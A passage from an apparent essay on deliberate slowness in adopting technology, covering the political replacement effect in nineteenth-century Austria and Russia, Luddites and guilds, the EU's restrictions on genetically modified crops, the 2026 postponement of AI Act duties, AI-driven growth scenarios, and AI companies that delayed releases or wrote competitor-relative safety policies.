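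Industry grew quickly after these reforms, which suggests that policy had been holding it back. Some of this growth might have happened without them, since by the late 1850s Russia could buy better locomotives and copy methods that other countries had already tested.

### Why a ruler might block progress

More industry would have given both emperors more to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the emperors' reluctance to industrialize to the "political replacement effect". An innovation can make a country richer but also make its ruler more likely to lose power, and with it the ability to tax. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate a ruler after he loses power.

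In each round of their model, the ruler either adopts an innovation, which multiplies the country's output by α (a number above 1), or blocks it. A random draw then sets how much the citizens would lose by replacing him. This loss can be negative, because citizens may be better off without an incompetent ruler. If he has innovated, the loss averages µ, which measures his advantage over challengers. If he has blocked the innovation, it averages γµ, where γ is at least 1. Blocking makes him harder to remove because he knows which regions are dangerous and can keep his troops there, whereas new industries may create unrest anywhere. Finally, the citizens either keep him or replace him with a newcomer, who always innovates.

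Citizens who already have the innovation replace the ruler only if the cost is below zero. Citizens who lack it would gain α − 1 from a new ruler, so they replace the old one whenever the cost is below that. The possible costs spread evenly over half a unit on either side of their average. The ruler therefore keeps power with probability ½ + µ if he innovates and ½ + γµ − (α − 1) if he blocks. Keeping power is worth α times as much to him if he has innovated, because he taxes a larger output. He blocks when

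½ + γµ − (α − 1) > α(½ + µ),

which can be rearranged as

γ > α + (3/2)(α − 1)/µ.

The ruler blocks innovation when it would destroy much of his advantage and raise output only modestly. Both formulas assume that the two probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If a ruler who blocks is already certain to survive, his survival probability stays at 1.

Suppose an innovation raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and the ruler's advantage is three times as large if he blocks it (γ = 3).

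| Ruler's advantage (µ) | Chance of survival if he blocks, which is also the value of blocking | Chance of survival if he innovates | Value of innovating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Innovates |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.77 | Blocks |
| 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 | Innovates |

A ruler with no advantage innovates because citizens will probably remove him if he doesn't. A very secure ruler innovates because he will almost certainly survive anyway. A ruler between these extremes is safe only as long as nothing changes, so he blocks innovation. With these numbers, blocking is his better choice when µ is between about 0.08 and 0.41.

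Acemoglu and Robinson place the nineteenth-century United States at the low end of this scale, because its elites were weak and faced strong political competition. Britain and post-1850s Germany are at the high end, because their landowners were secure. Russia and the Habsburg Empire are in the middle. Elites in both empires also had more reason to block industry because they drew large incomes from peasant labour, which they would lose along with their power, and because poorly educated workers reduced the likely gains from industry.

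An outside threat makes blocking riskier for a ruler, because lower output makes his country easier to invade and an invader would remove him. He now has to multiply the value of each option by his chance of escaping invasion. Suppose µ is 0.1. Without a threat, blocking is worth 0.70 and innovating 0.66, so he blocks. If he has a 50% chance of escaping invasion when he blocks and a 55% chance when he innovates, blocking is worth 0.35 and innovating about 0.36, so he innovates. A ruler with µ at 0.2 would still block, because the threat in this example raises the value of innovating, relative to blocking, by at most 10%.

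The model explains clearly why a government might fear a technology that would enrich it, and Francis's remark about railways is direct evidence of such a fear. It explains less convincingly which countries industrialised. Acemoglu and Robinson have no independent measure of µ, so they estimate each country's level already knowing whether it industrialised. They call these interpretations speculative and ask for better measures of political competition. Arslanov (2016) finds a systematic bias in how the pair interpret historical cases in their wider work on institutions.

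Germany is a somewhat better test because the same landowners changed their minds. Before the revolutions of 1848, Prussia's landed nobles, the Junkers, opposed factories in the east because they feared socialism, and the state was suspicious of railways. From the 1850s the nobles allied themselves with the industrialists, which secured their political position, and they became much more willing to accept industry. The model predicts this change, but the nobles could also see Britain and France getting ahead, which may have influenced them too.

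### Why the British government sided with the machine owners

In Britain, the strongest resistance to machines came from workers. The best known were the Luddites, textile workers who broke into mills and smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816. According to *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018), the British government took an increasingly harsh view of such attacks because it thought mechanisation critical to the country's position in trade. It sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to the Peninsular War against Napoleon in 1808.

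The workers had few other ways to slow the adoption of machines. Most could not vote, and Parliament rejected their petitions. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey told the business magazine Acumen that the government "essentially forced mechanisation onto the population" (*We have been here before*).

Frey and colleagues report that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages by only 14%. Working hours grew by about 20% over a similar period, so real hourly pay probably fell. In Northamptonshire, factory competition destroyed the local worsted industry, and for decades former weavers crowded into farm work that paid much less than weaving once had. Some other estimates of wages in this period are more favourable, but the weavers' losses are hard to dispute. The Luddites' grandchildren did benefit, but Frey argues in *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for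 workers to revolt* (2019) that the Luddites were right to fight back because they were not going to benefit themselves.

Competition therefore influenced even the leading industrial country. Britain was ahead of its rivals by 1800, but its government was protecting exports and preparing for future wars, and it was fighting Napoleon during the Luddite risings. It could still have eased the weavers' losses without stopping the looms. Profits' share of national income doubled during these decades, so the money existed, but the people who needed it had little influence over Parliament.

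### Guilds and competition between cities

Craft guilds, the associations that controlled skilled trades in many towns, resisted machines more successfully than the Luddites. Many guilds blocked labour-saving technology, whereas the Luddite movement lasted only about six years, according to the economics website VoxEU. Desmet, Greif and Parente (2020), in *Spatial competition, innovation and institutions*, propose that a guild's success depended on how much its city competed with others nearby.

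If a town's weavers' guild keeps out a machine that makes cloth more cheaply, and the nearest rival town is far away, local buyers have to pay the guild's price and the weavers keep their income. If the rival is close and adopts the machine, its cheap cloth reaches the first town's market, and the weavers lose customers whether or not they admit the machine, so resistance gains them little. In most earlier theories, industry needed a market large enough to cover the fixed cost of new machinery. On the account given here, size alone is not enough, because a large market of isolated towns can leave every guild in control of its own trade.

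Desmet and colleagues support this with historical evidence on guilds and innovation in England and China. They also fitted a model to data on how closely cities competed in each country, and it correctly predicted when each industrialised, with England well ahead. But two countries are a very small sample, and these two differed in many other ways. In the published version, they accordingly write of a "possible contribution" of competition between cities.

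This is competitive selection at the scale of a market town, which may explain why an emperor could hold out longer than a guild. Francis ruled every city in his empire, so no town could lawfully build a railway he had refused to another. The Japanese shoguns had similar control over their lords. Foreign competition remained, but it arrived slowly, especially where tariffs or distance kept foreign goods out.

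### Did slowness bring the empires down?

Historians typically blame economic backwardness for the Habsburg Empire's weakness and its collapse during and after the First World War. Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per person, which show how far both empires fell behind. The estimates set Britain's 1900 level at 100.

| | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
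|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Japan | 7 | 7 | 20 |

Britain gained most of its lead over the two empires before 1860, while their governments were restricting industry or had only just stopped. Germany gained most of its lead after that, when both governments were promoting industry. The early restrictions may have had lasting effects, but they can't fully explain why Austria-Hungary was so much weaker than Germany in 1913.

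The political consequences came slowly. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, Emperor Francis Joseph had to share power with the Hungarian elites. Macmillan's *Francis Joseph and the Creation of the Austro-Hungarian Monarchy* describes the settlement of 1867, which gave Hungary control of its internal affairs and left foreign policy to Vienna. The empire lasted another 51 years, and the Russian monarchy survived for 61 years after the Crimean War. Germany, which had industrialised much faster than either, also lost its emperor in November 1918, so backwardness was not the only thing that could destroy a monarchy in the First World War.

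These dates are only weak evidence that a country can safely go slowly today. Both empires were great powers with large armies, and several rivals preferred to weaken rather than destroy them. A small state with equally underdeveloped railways might not have lasted as long.

Russia's efforts to catch up by industrialising after the Crimean War may have destabilised the country. Acemoglu and Robinson link this industrialisation to unrest in the cities and eventually to the revolution of 1905. The landed nobility declined while the number of industrial workers grew, much as Nicholas's officials had feared. If the link is right, the earlier delay harmed Russia twice, first by leaving it weak in 1854 and then by forcing it to change in a hurry.

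Bairoch's figures give this argument only weak support. Between 1860 and 1913, industrial output per person grew about 2.5 times in Russia, 2.9 times in Austria-Hungary and Japan, and 5.7 times in Germany. Russia grew slowest, yet it alone had a revolution on the scale of 1905, and that revolution broke out while Russia was losing a war to Japan. National averages can hide sudden growth in a few cities, so the speed of industrialization may still have contributed to the revolution. But Russia's rulers had also kept nearly all political power, which left angry workers few lawful ways to seek change. Britain's landowners, by contrast, extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and kept much of their influence throughout.

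### Slowing change for the public's sake

Francis and Nicholas deliberately slowed new technology but did little to help their subjects prepare for it. Neither built an effective system of mass education, and both saw an informed public as a danger. Cvrcek argues in *Was the Industrial Revolution censored in Austria before 1848?* that the 1848 revolution helped Austria's economy mainly through reforms that outlasted its defeat. These loosened controls on the press, improved technical education and made it easier to form associations that spread knowledge. If this is right, the old regime had restricted what would have helped Austrians cope with industry. A government that slows a technology for its people's benefit would need to expand schooling and open debate during the delay. Outsiders can look at whether it does so to judge if its stated motive is sincere.

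The political replacement effect applies to better-intentioned governments too. Any ruler who controls the speed of a technology will be tempted to slow the parts that threaten his own position and to call this caution. The Habsburg monarchy later protected itself while letting railways spread. *Named for Imperial Highnesses* reports that Vienna's East Station had to be low so that the guns of the nearby Arsenal could fire on the city centre during an uprising. The height restriction did nothing for the public, but it shows that a government can often deal with a particular danger without holding back a whole industry.

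Governments can also choose which parts of a technology to adopt quickly. Before 1850 the Prussian state took little interest in industry unless it had a military use. Such a policy leaves a country poorer than it could be, but it avoids the worst of what happened to Russia in the Crimea. Nicholas's engineers had already built 400 miles of excellent railway. A similar line from Moscow towards the Black Sea would have helped his army more in 1854 than a cotton mill in every town, and would have changed most Russians' lives far less.

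## The European Union as a slow adopter: genetically modified crops and AI rules

For nearly thirty years the European Union (EU) has kept most genetically modified crops out of its fields, while farmers in the Americas have planted them widely. Europe faced no military threat over this choice, so the case separates commercial competition from the military competition that Russia and Japan could not avoid. More recently the EU passed a broad law on AI, then postponed much of the law before those parts took effect, partly out of concern for European companies.

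A genetically modified crop carries genes that scientists have inserted, for instance to make maize poisonous to caterpillars or to let soybeans survive a weedkiller. Large-scale planting began in 1996. In *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops*, Park, McFarlane and colleagues put the area planted worldwide at 134 million hectares in 2009. At the time, modified crops grew on roughly 0.1 million of the EU's about 102 million hectares of arable land.

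### The halt in approvals

EU law already required official approval for every modified crop before anyone could sell or grow it. In late 1998 the approvals stopped, although nobody had passed a law to stop them. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, a WTO panel later found that five member states, EU bodies or both had prevented approvals by acting or failing to act. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, describe a political decision to approve nothing more until the EU had a stricter system. Once the EU had new rules on labelling and tracing modified food, the European Commission (the EU's executive) ended the pause in 2004 by approving a modified sweetcorn for import.

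The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panels judge trade disputes between member countries. The panel ruled against the EU in September 2006. According to the WTO's summary (2006), the panel found that a general halt had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003, and that several member states had banned crops without a proper risk assessment. These bans were hard to defend because, as Howse and Horn point out, the EU's own regulators had already judged the same crops safe. The panel did not rule on whether modified crops are safe.

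Losing the WTO case changed little about what European farmers grow. An EU spokesman said the situation was already "fundamentally different" because the EU had decided ten applications since 2003, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. But most approvals covered imports, not cultivation. In 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, then suspended the request. In 2015 the EU let each member state ban cultivation without having to dispute a crop's safety, and nineteen of the 28 members did so for all or part of their territory. European farmers can still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. Spain and Portugal grow nearly all of it, on well under 100,000 hectares.

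Europe has recently relaxed its rules on gene editing, which alters a plant's own genes and need not add any from another species. The best-known editing tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants came under the existing rules for genetically modified crops, which in practice kept them out of fields too. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the regulation that replaced this arrangement in June 2026. Edited plants that count as equivalent to conventional ones will follow a simpler procedure, while the rest stay under the old rules. Member states may still ban the cultivation of plants that remain under the old rules, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. Edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no route to approval.

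Competition was one of the reasons for the change. The summary of the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) lists farmers' competitiveness and lower dependence on imports among the expected benefits. But the EU is still moving slowly. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, and most of it will apply only after a two-year implementation period (Brunton, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*, 2026).

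### What the delay cost

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of modified soybeans, maize and cotton from farms and field trials around the world. On average, adoption reduced pesticide use by 37%, raised yields by 22% and raised farmers' profits by 68%. European farmers would probably have gained less, because yields and profits rose more in developing countries than in rich ones, and because much of Europe's arable land grows wheat and barley, for which hardly any modified seed has ever been on sale.

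Estimates for Europe are smaller. ISAAA's *EU Losing Out on Contributions to Sustainable Farming from Biotech Crops* (2009) reports that growers of the one permitted genetically modified maize earned an average of €186 more per hectare in 2007, or €20.6 million in total. Planting it on 2.25 to 4 million hectares would have brought in €160 million to €247 million a year. The US Congressional Research Service (2006) describes ISAAA as a supporter of the technology, so these figures are unlikely to be too low. A study by a Washington research centre, reported by BioWorld (2003), estimated that modified maize, sugar beet and potatoes together would raise European farm income by more than €1 billion. Even if that gain was annual, it equalled about 0.01% of the EU's output at the time.

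The estimated gain is also small under deliberately generous assumptions. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that farmers worldwide have gained an average of $106 per hectare of modified crops. If every arable hectare in the EU had earned that much, farmers would have gained about $10.8 billion a year, or roughly 0.05% of the EU's economy of about $20 trillion.

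These estimates leave out the effect on research. In 2012 BASF, a German chemical company, announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. A country that won't let farmers grow modified crops may eventually lose the people who know how to develop them, and this loss is harder to reverse than a few poor harvests. The estimates also leave out what Europeans gained. Many did not want to eat modified food, and paying slightly more for food they trusted was not necessarily a mistake. Howse and Horn argue that people increasingly treat food as a question of how to live rightly, as well as of measurable risk.

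### Why Europe could afford it

Farming makes up a little over 1% of the EU's economy, so a 20% improvement in the whole sector's productivity would produce a one-time increase of about 0.2% or 0.3% in total output. Guns and railways were different because a state that lacked them could lose a war.

Europe also imports large amounts of the modified crops it does not grow. It buys roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mainly for animal feed and mostly from countries where nearly all soy is modified. Shops do not have to label the resulting meat, milk and eggs as modified. European livestock farmers therefore get most of the benefit of cheap modified soy, but crop growers do not. These imports made the policy less expensive but also less consistent, because farmers may feed their animals modified soybeans that they are not allowed to plant.

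Europe's large market also gave it some influence over other countries' choices. In May 2004 Monsanto, an American seed company, shelved a wheat that tolerated its weedkiller Roundup. Many American and Canadian growers had opposed the wheat because grain from different farms mixes in trucks and silos, and they feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse their whole harvest. Monsanto also said that the area planted with spring wheat had shrunk, so foreign buyers were not its only reason. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, the United States complained to the WTO panel that Europe's moratorium had contributed to restrictions on modified crops in developing countries. This was an accusation by a party to the case, but it fits what the wheat growers feared. Europe slowed its rivals because they did not want to lose European customers, and it did so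 without the kind of trade measures that the ozone treaty directs against non-members.

Exporters did not give up genetically modified maize, soybeans or cotton, however, because they had other buyers, including European feed companies. American industry groups estimated their lost exports at about $300 million a year, which hurt some maize growers but was far too little to make the United States change course. A large market can evidently delay a marginal product but not stop one that is profitable elsewhere.

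Europe would find it harder to use its market in the same way with AI. Wheat growers could not easily keep modified grain apart from the rest, but a software company can sell one version in Europe and another in the United States. In 2024 Apple and Meta, citing EU rules, withheld some AI features from European users but offered them elsewhere. An American bank can also use an AI system in its New York office without European permission.

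### The postponement of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and attaches most of its detailed duties to uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep records and ensure that a human can oversee them. The Act thus mostly governs how people use AI, although it also places some duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

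On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties. The Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The amended law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (law firm COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the main duties would have begun.

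| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National schemes for testing AI under a regulator's supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

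The main postponement is longer in practice than the sixteen months in the table. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) lets a company that starts selling a type of high-risk system before the new date keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A recruitment program that would have needed checks if it had gone on sale in 2027 may now be sold without them for years.

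The amendments did not loosen every rule. Companies launching new systems still had to mark AI-generated content from August 2026, and the duties on makers of general-purpose models stayed in force. The amendments also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

Legislators gave administrative reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities meant to check it, and this made compliance more expensive than expected. But the wider package was openly meant to improve competitiveness. In the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Marilena Raouna, a minister from Cyprus, which was then chairing the Council of member states' ministers, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high-risk AI rules until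 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025) also mentions opposition to Europe's technology rules from business and the US government. A Commission official told reporters that "simplification is not deregulation".

Late standards explain why the EU delayed the high-risk duties, but not why it also weakened the duty on companies to train their staff in using AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that the changes to the training duty would save businesses about €223 million a year, more than any other part of its proposal. The delay to the high-risk duties would save them between €68 million and €204 million. Even €204 million is only about 0.001% of the EU's annual output, so the delay can hardly have a visible effect on Europe's growth unless compliance discourages companies in ways that the estimate leaves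 out.

The best defence of the delay is that companies should not be held to a duty that nobody can show they have met. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), an industry association paper, criticises the lack of standards and guidance and argues that the approaching deadline was distorting the debate over what needed fixing. Small companies had a particular case for more time because they can't easily pay lawyers to guess what a future standard will require. The Commission originally wanted the duties to start some months after the standards or other aids were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as a technology industry association had requested. Fixed dates make planning easier, but if the standards are late again in 2027, companies will have the same complaint.

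Consumer groups and other campaigners opposed the delay, and Niestadt notes that the Commission did not separately assess the proposal's effects. The Commission called its changes technical, but a job applicant rejected by a faulty program in early 2027 will have less protection than the EU promised in 2024.

### Do deregulatory races defeat themselves?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri objects more generally to what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief holds only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation significantly, and the country ends up safer. Abiri thinks all three assumptions fail. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards to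 get ahead gains only a few months' advantage. Its rivals then drop theirs too, which leaves the ranking unchanged and everyone in more danger.

This argument is convincing when the danger crosses borders, as it would with AI that helps people make biological weapons. It applies less well to the EU's delay. Faulty recruitment software in Milan mostly harms people in Milan and does not make the United States less safe. The EU can therefore regulate such systems itself without waiting for anyone else, and bad rules would mainly harm its own residents.

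Abiri's evidence that rules help innovation is weaker. He cites a study in which financial start-ups raised 15% more money after joining a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing new products under a regulator's supervision. But regulators often relax some rules inside a sandbox, so the result doesn't show that companies would welcome the full rules. He also cites a survey in which 67% of participants in a pilot programme said that a voluntary American framework for managing AI risks had streamlined their work. Companies that volunteer for such a programme are probably the ones most likely to find the framework useful.

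His point about short leads also supports cautious adoption. If a rival's advantage disappears within about a year because everyone copies it, a country that waits a year can copy it too and avoid the early mistakes. Europe then loses some income while it waits but keeps its international standing. Waiting does serious harm only if the leader's advantage grows faster than a follower can copy it.

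### How far behind a slow economy falls

If two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 2% a year while the other grows at a faster rate *r*, then after *t* years the slower economy's output is (1.02 / (1 + *r*))^*t* times the faster one's.

| Rival's yearly growth | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | 91% | 78% |
| 5% | 87% | 75% | 48% |
| 10% | 69% | 47% | 15% |
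| 20% | 44% | 20% | 1.7% |

A country with 78% of its rival's output is still a serious power that can pay for a modern army or attract an ally, while one with less than 2% depends almost entirely on its rival's goodwill. In both cases the country's people are equally well off by their own past standards, because 25 years of 2% growth has made their economy 64% larger. But if the rival has grown 20% a year, they have lost the ability to bargain, or to outbid anyone for scarce things such as energy and computer chips.

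The one-point gap in annual growth is already larger than any gap Europe's crop policy could have caused. Even on the generous estimate of 0.05% of output, the policy cost less than a month's growth. The usual arguments about regulation and competitiveness concern gaps of around one point or less. A one-point gap takes about 70 years to halve a country's size relative to a rival, while a rival growing at 20% a year would halve it in a little over four years.

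### Could AI produce the larger gap?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that one country might do so, though he calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively. At present a country can't quickly turn its income into more workers. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do both mental and physical work, it could spend income on computers and robots that would produce more income to buy more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger, instead of staying at a roughly constant rate.

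Davidson represents this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. If a leader of size 1 starts at 2% growth, a follower of size 0.5 starts at 1%. After 25 years the leader has reached 2.0 and the follower 0.67, so the follower has dropped from half the leader's size to a third. After 40 years it is a sixth of the leader's size, and after 49 years about 2%. In year 50 the formula gives the leader infinite output, so the model must break down some time before then, as real economies would run into limits on land, energy and materials.

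Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If the United States kept its present share of about 25% of world output, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. He finds it plausible that AI could raise the United States' share above half, or that the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half, could outgrow the rest together. For Europe, a lot would depend on whether it belonged to that bloc.

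The objection that troubles him most is diffusion, the spread of technology from inventors to copiers. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt methods others had already worked out. An AI leader would have trouble preventing this. Its companies would want to sell abroad, and buyers can take a robot apart or train their own AI on a foreign system's answers. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. In one of his examples, American AI systems teach German factory workers to build better robots, so the robots end up in Germany. He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

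A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks the paper overrates copying. The commenter argues that once AI systems do the research themselves, no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could steal them, so even a small country with a head start of some years could outgrow everyone else unless they attacked it or cut off its trade. This might well protect the newest research. But a company has to sell something to earn money from its research, and whatever it sells abroad raises its customers' output too. To leave Europe behind, American companies would have to turn away European buyers or charge them so much that most of the gain stayed in the United States. High prices are more likely than refusals to sell, particularly if only one company has the best system. In a related point about the AI Act, a European association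 of small technology companies warned that simpler rules would not by themselves reduce dependence on foreign technology.

### Slow diffusion within an economy

Even the leader has to get AI into its own offices, factories and hospitals, which has usually taken decades with new technologies. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied only about half of the mechanical power in American factories around 1920. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before electricity was much better than steam. AI can spread faster because it runs on computers and phones that people already own, but a hospital still has to change its procedures and retrain its staff. Davidson himself notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

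How far a slow adopter falls behind depends on how much of the work AI takes over. Output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s*) if AI takes over a share *s* of all work at negligible cost, the displaced workers move to the remaining work, and machines and materials keep up. If AI takes over 30% of the work, output rises by 43%. Spread over ten years, this lifts growth from 2% to a little under 6% a year, and a country that adopts nothing in that time ends up with 70% of the adopter's output. That is a serious loss, but the country can recover by adopting the same systems later.

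Growth of 20% a year for 25 years, by contrast, multiplies output about 95 times. If ordinary progress still supplied 2% a year, AI would have to do more than 98% of all the work, including building houses and caring for the old. Davidson's scenario assumes something like this, with robots that build more robots. So the two situations differ mainly in whether AI can do nearly all physical work, and a government can watch for that. If robots are still rare in building and nursing, its economy is probably in no danger of being left behind within a few years.

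Watching others helps only if the government can then act quickly. Suppose the EU grew at 2% for five years while a rival of equal size grew at 20%, and then matched the rival's rate. Its output would stay at 44% of the rival's, about four and a half years behind, unless copying the rival let it grow faster still. The EU has been much slower with crops, where its new rules on edited plants will mostly apply only sixteen years after the invention of CRISPR. After sixteen years of 2% growth, the EU's output would be 86% of an initially equal rival's if the rival grew at 3%, but 7% if the rival grew at 20%. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties within eight months of the first proposal to do so, but changing a date is much easier than rebuilding an economy around machines.

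## AI companies that held back on their own

Europe's crop rules cost its farmers a little income each year for decades, but an AI company that holds back can lose business much faster because its customers can switch to a competitor in an afternoon. Google and Anthropic had working chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not put them on general release. In 2026, OpenAI slowed work on one model and cancelled the release of another. All three companies are still at or near the frontier, so holding back did not ruin them. But Google and Anthropic stopped waiting within four months of ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI's delays lasted only weeks.

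A company can hold back a finished model or stop training new ones. If it holds back a model, it loses sales, but its researchers can keep using the model and build its successor. Holding back the model protects the public from its misuse, but not from an accident inside the company. Stopping training costs more, and of these three companies, only OpenAI has publicly reported doing it.

### Google and LaMDA

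Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern chatbots, in 2017. In May 2021 the company announced LaMDA, a model built for open-ended conversation. Two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted to release a chatbot to the public. Google's managers refused, partly because they thought it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 to found Character.AI, a chatbot start-up. From August 2022 Google let small numbers of people try a restricted version of LaMDA.

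Google had commercial reasons for caution too. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers told staff that wrong answers would hurt the company's reputation more than a start-up's. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also have drawn people away from the search advertisements that earned Google more than $160 billion in 2022. As long as nobody else offered a good chatbot, Google lost almost nothing by waiting.

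ChatGPT changed this. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after its release, Google announced a public chatbot called Bard, based on LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard included a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who had tested Bard had asked the company not to launch it. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

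Google has since recovered most of what it lost. In 2024 it reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a deal with Character.AI that brought Shazeer back. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), Siegler describes a company that wasted a head start of years, caught up, perhaps took the lead, and had fallen behind again by August 2026. He suggests internal politics and a lack of focus as reasons for the second decline, which had nothing to do with caution. In October 2026 Alphabet said its chatbot, now called Gemini, had passed 1 billion monthly users. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's lead is larger than the difference between these figures, because Gemini's monthly count includes people who use it only once a month.

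### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the AI race. It began selling Claude on 14 March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

This restraint probably gave the world only a few extra months. If a company with a lead holds back, the public gets the technology later by the length of the delay or the lead, whichever is shorter. Anthropic waited about a year, but ChatGPT came out some six to eight months after the first Claude was ready. Google held LaMDA back for 22 months, which by the same reasoning delayed public chatbots by at most 18 months.

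Anthropic lost the chance to be the company people associate with chatbots. At the end of 2023 its sales were running at roughly $100 million a year, while OpenAI's were well over $1 billion. It recovered mainly by selling to businesses and programmers. Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. Its models also rank near the top. In September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra; Claims Lead Over Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI's newest model was slightly ahead of Anthropic's on a general coding test and behind it on a broader index of intelligence.

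Google and Anthropic are both favourable examples because both had the money to wait. Google could rely on revenue from search advertising, and Anthropic had raised $580 million in April 2022, so it did not need customers immediately. A start-up with three months' cash that waited a year would have closed, and few people would now remember that it had held back.

### How safety policies treat rivals

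Since 2023 the leading companies have published policies that set out in advance how they will handle dangerous models. A typical policy lists capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it crosses each one. Safeguards take time to build, so a company that follows such a policy may have to go slower than a rival without one.

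OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has developed or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

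Other companies have similar clauses. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these allowed for comparison with rivals' models, openly or by implication. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still allowed for weaker security around a model if others at least as capable were publicly available with weaker security.

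The reasoning behind these clauses is that a company's strict safeguards may not prevent many crimes if criminals can get the same help from another company's model. Companies in a stag hunt would also want to match one another.

Matching requires each company to know what the others are doing, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can know this. In 2025 Anthropic could not be certain whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed one of the company's thresholds, so it could hardly have judged a competitor's model. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a small company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a company with a billion users would add a great deal of harm by relaxing its own rules to match.

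Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose five companies each relax their safeguards four times, and each change raises the total risk by 2%, which the company considers too little to matter. The total risk ends up 49% higher. OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than the offending competitor prevents it from becoming the least careful company, but it can still weaken its safeguards as that competitor weakens its own. The least careful developer then largely determines how careful the others are.

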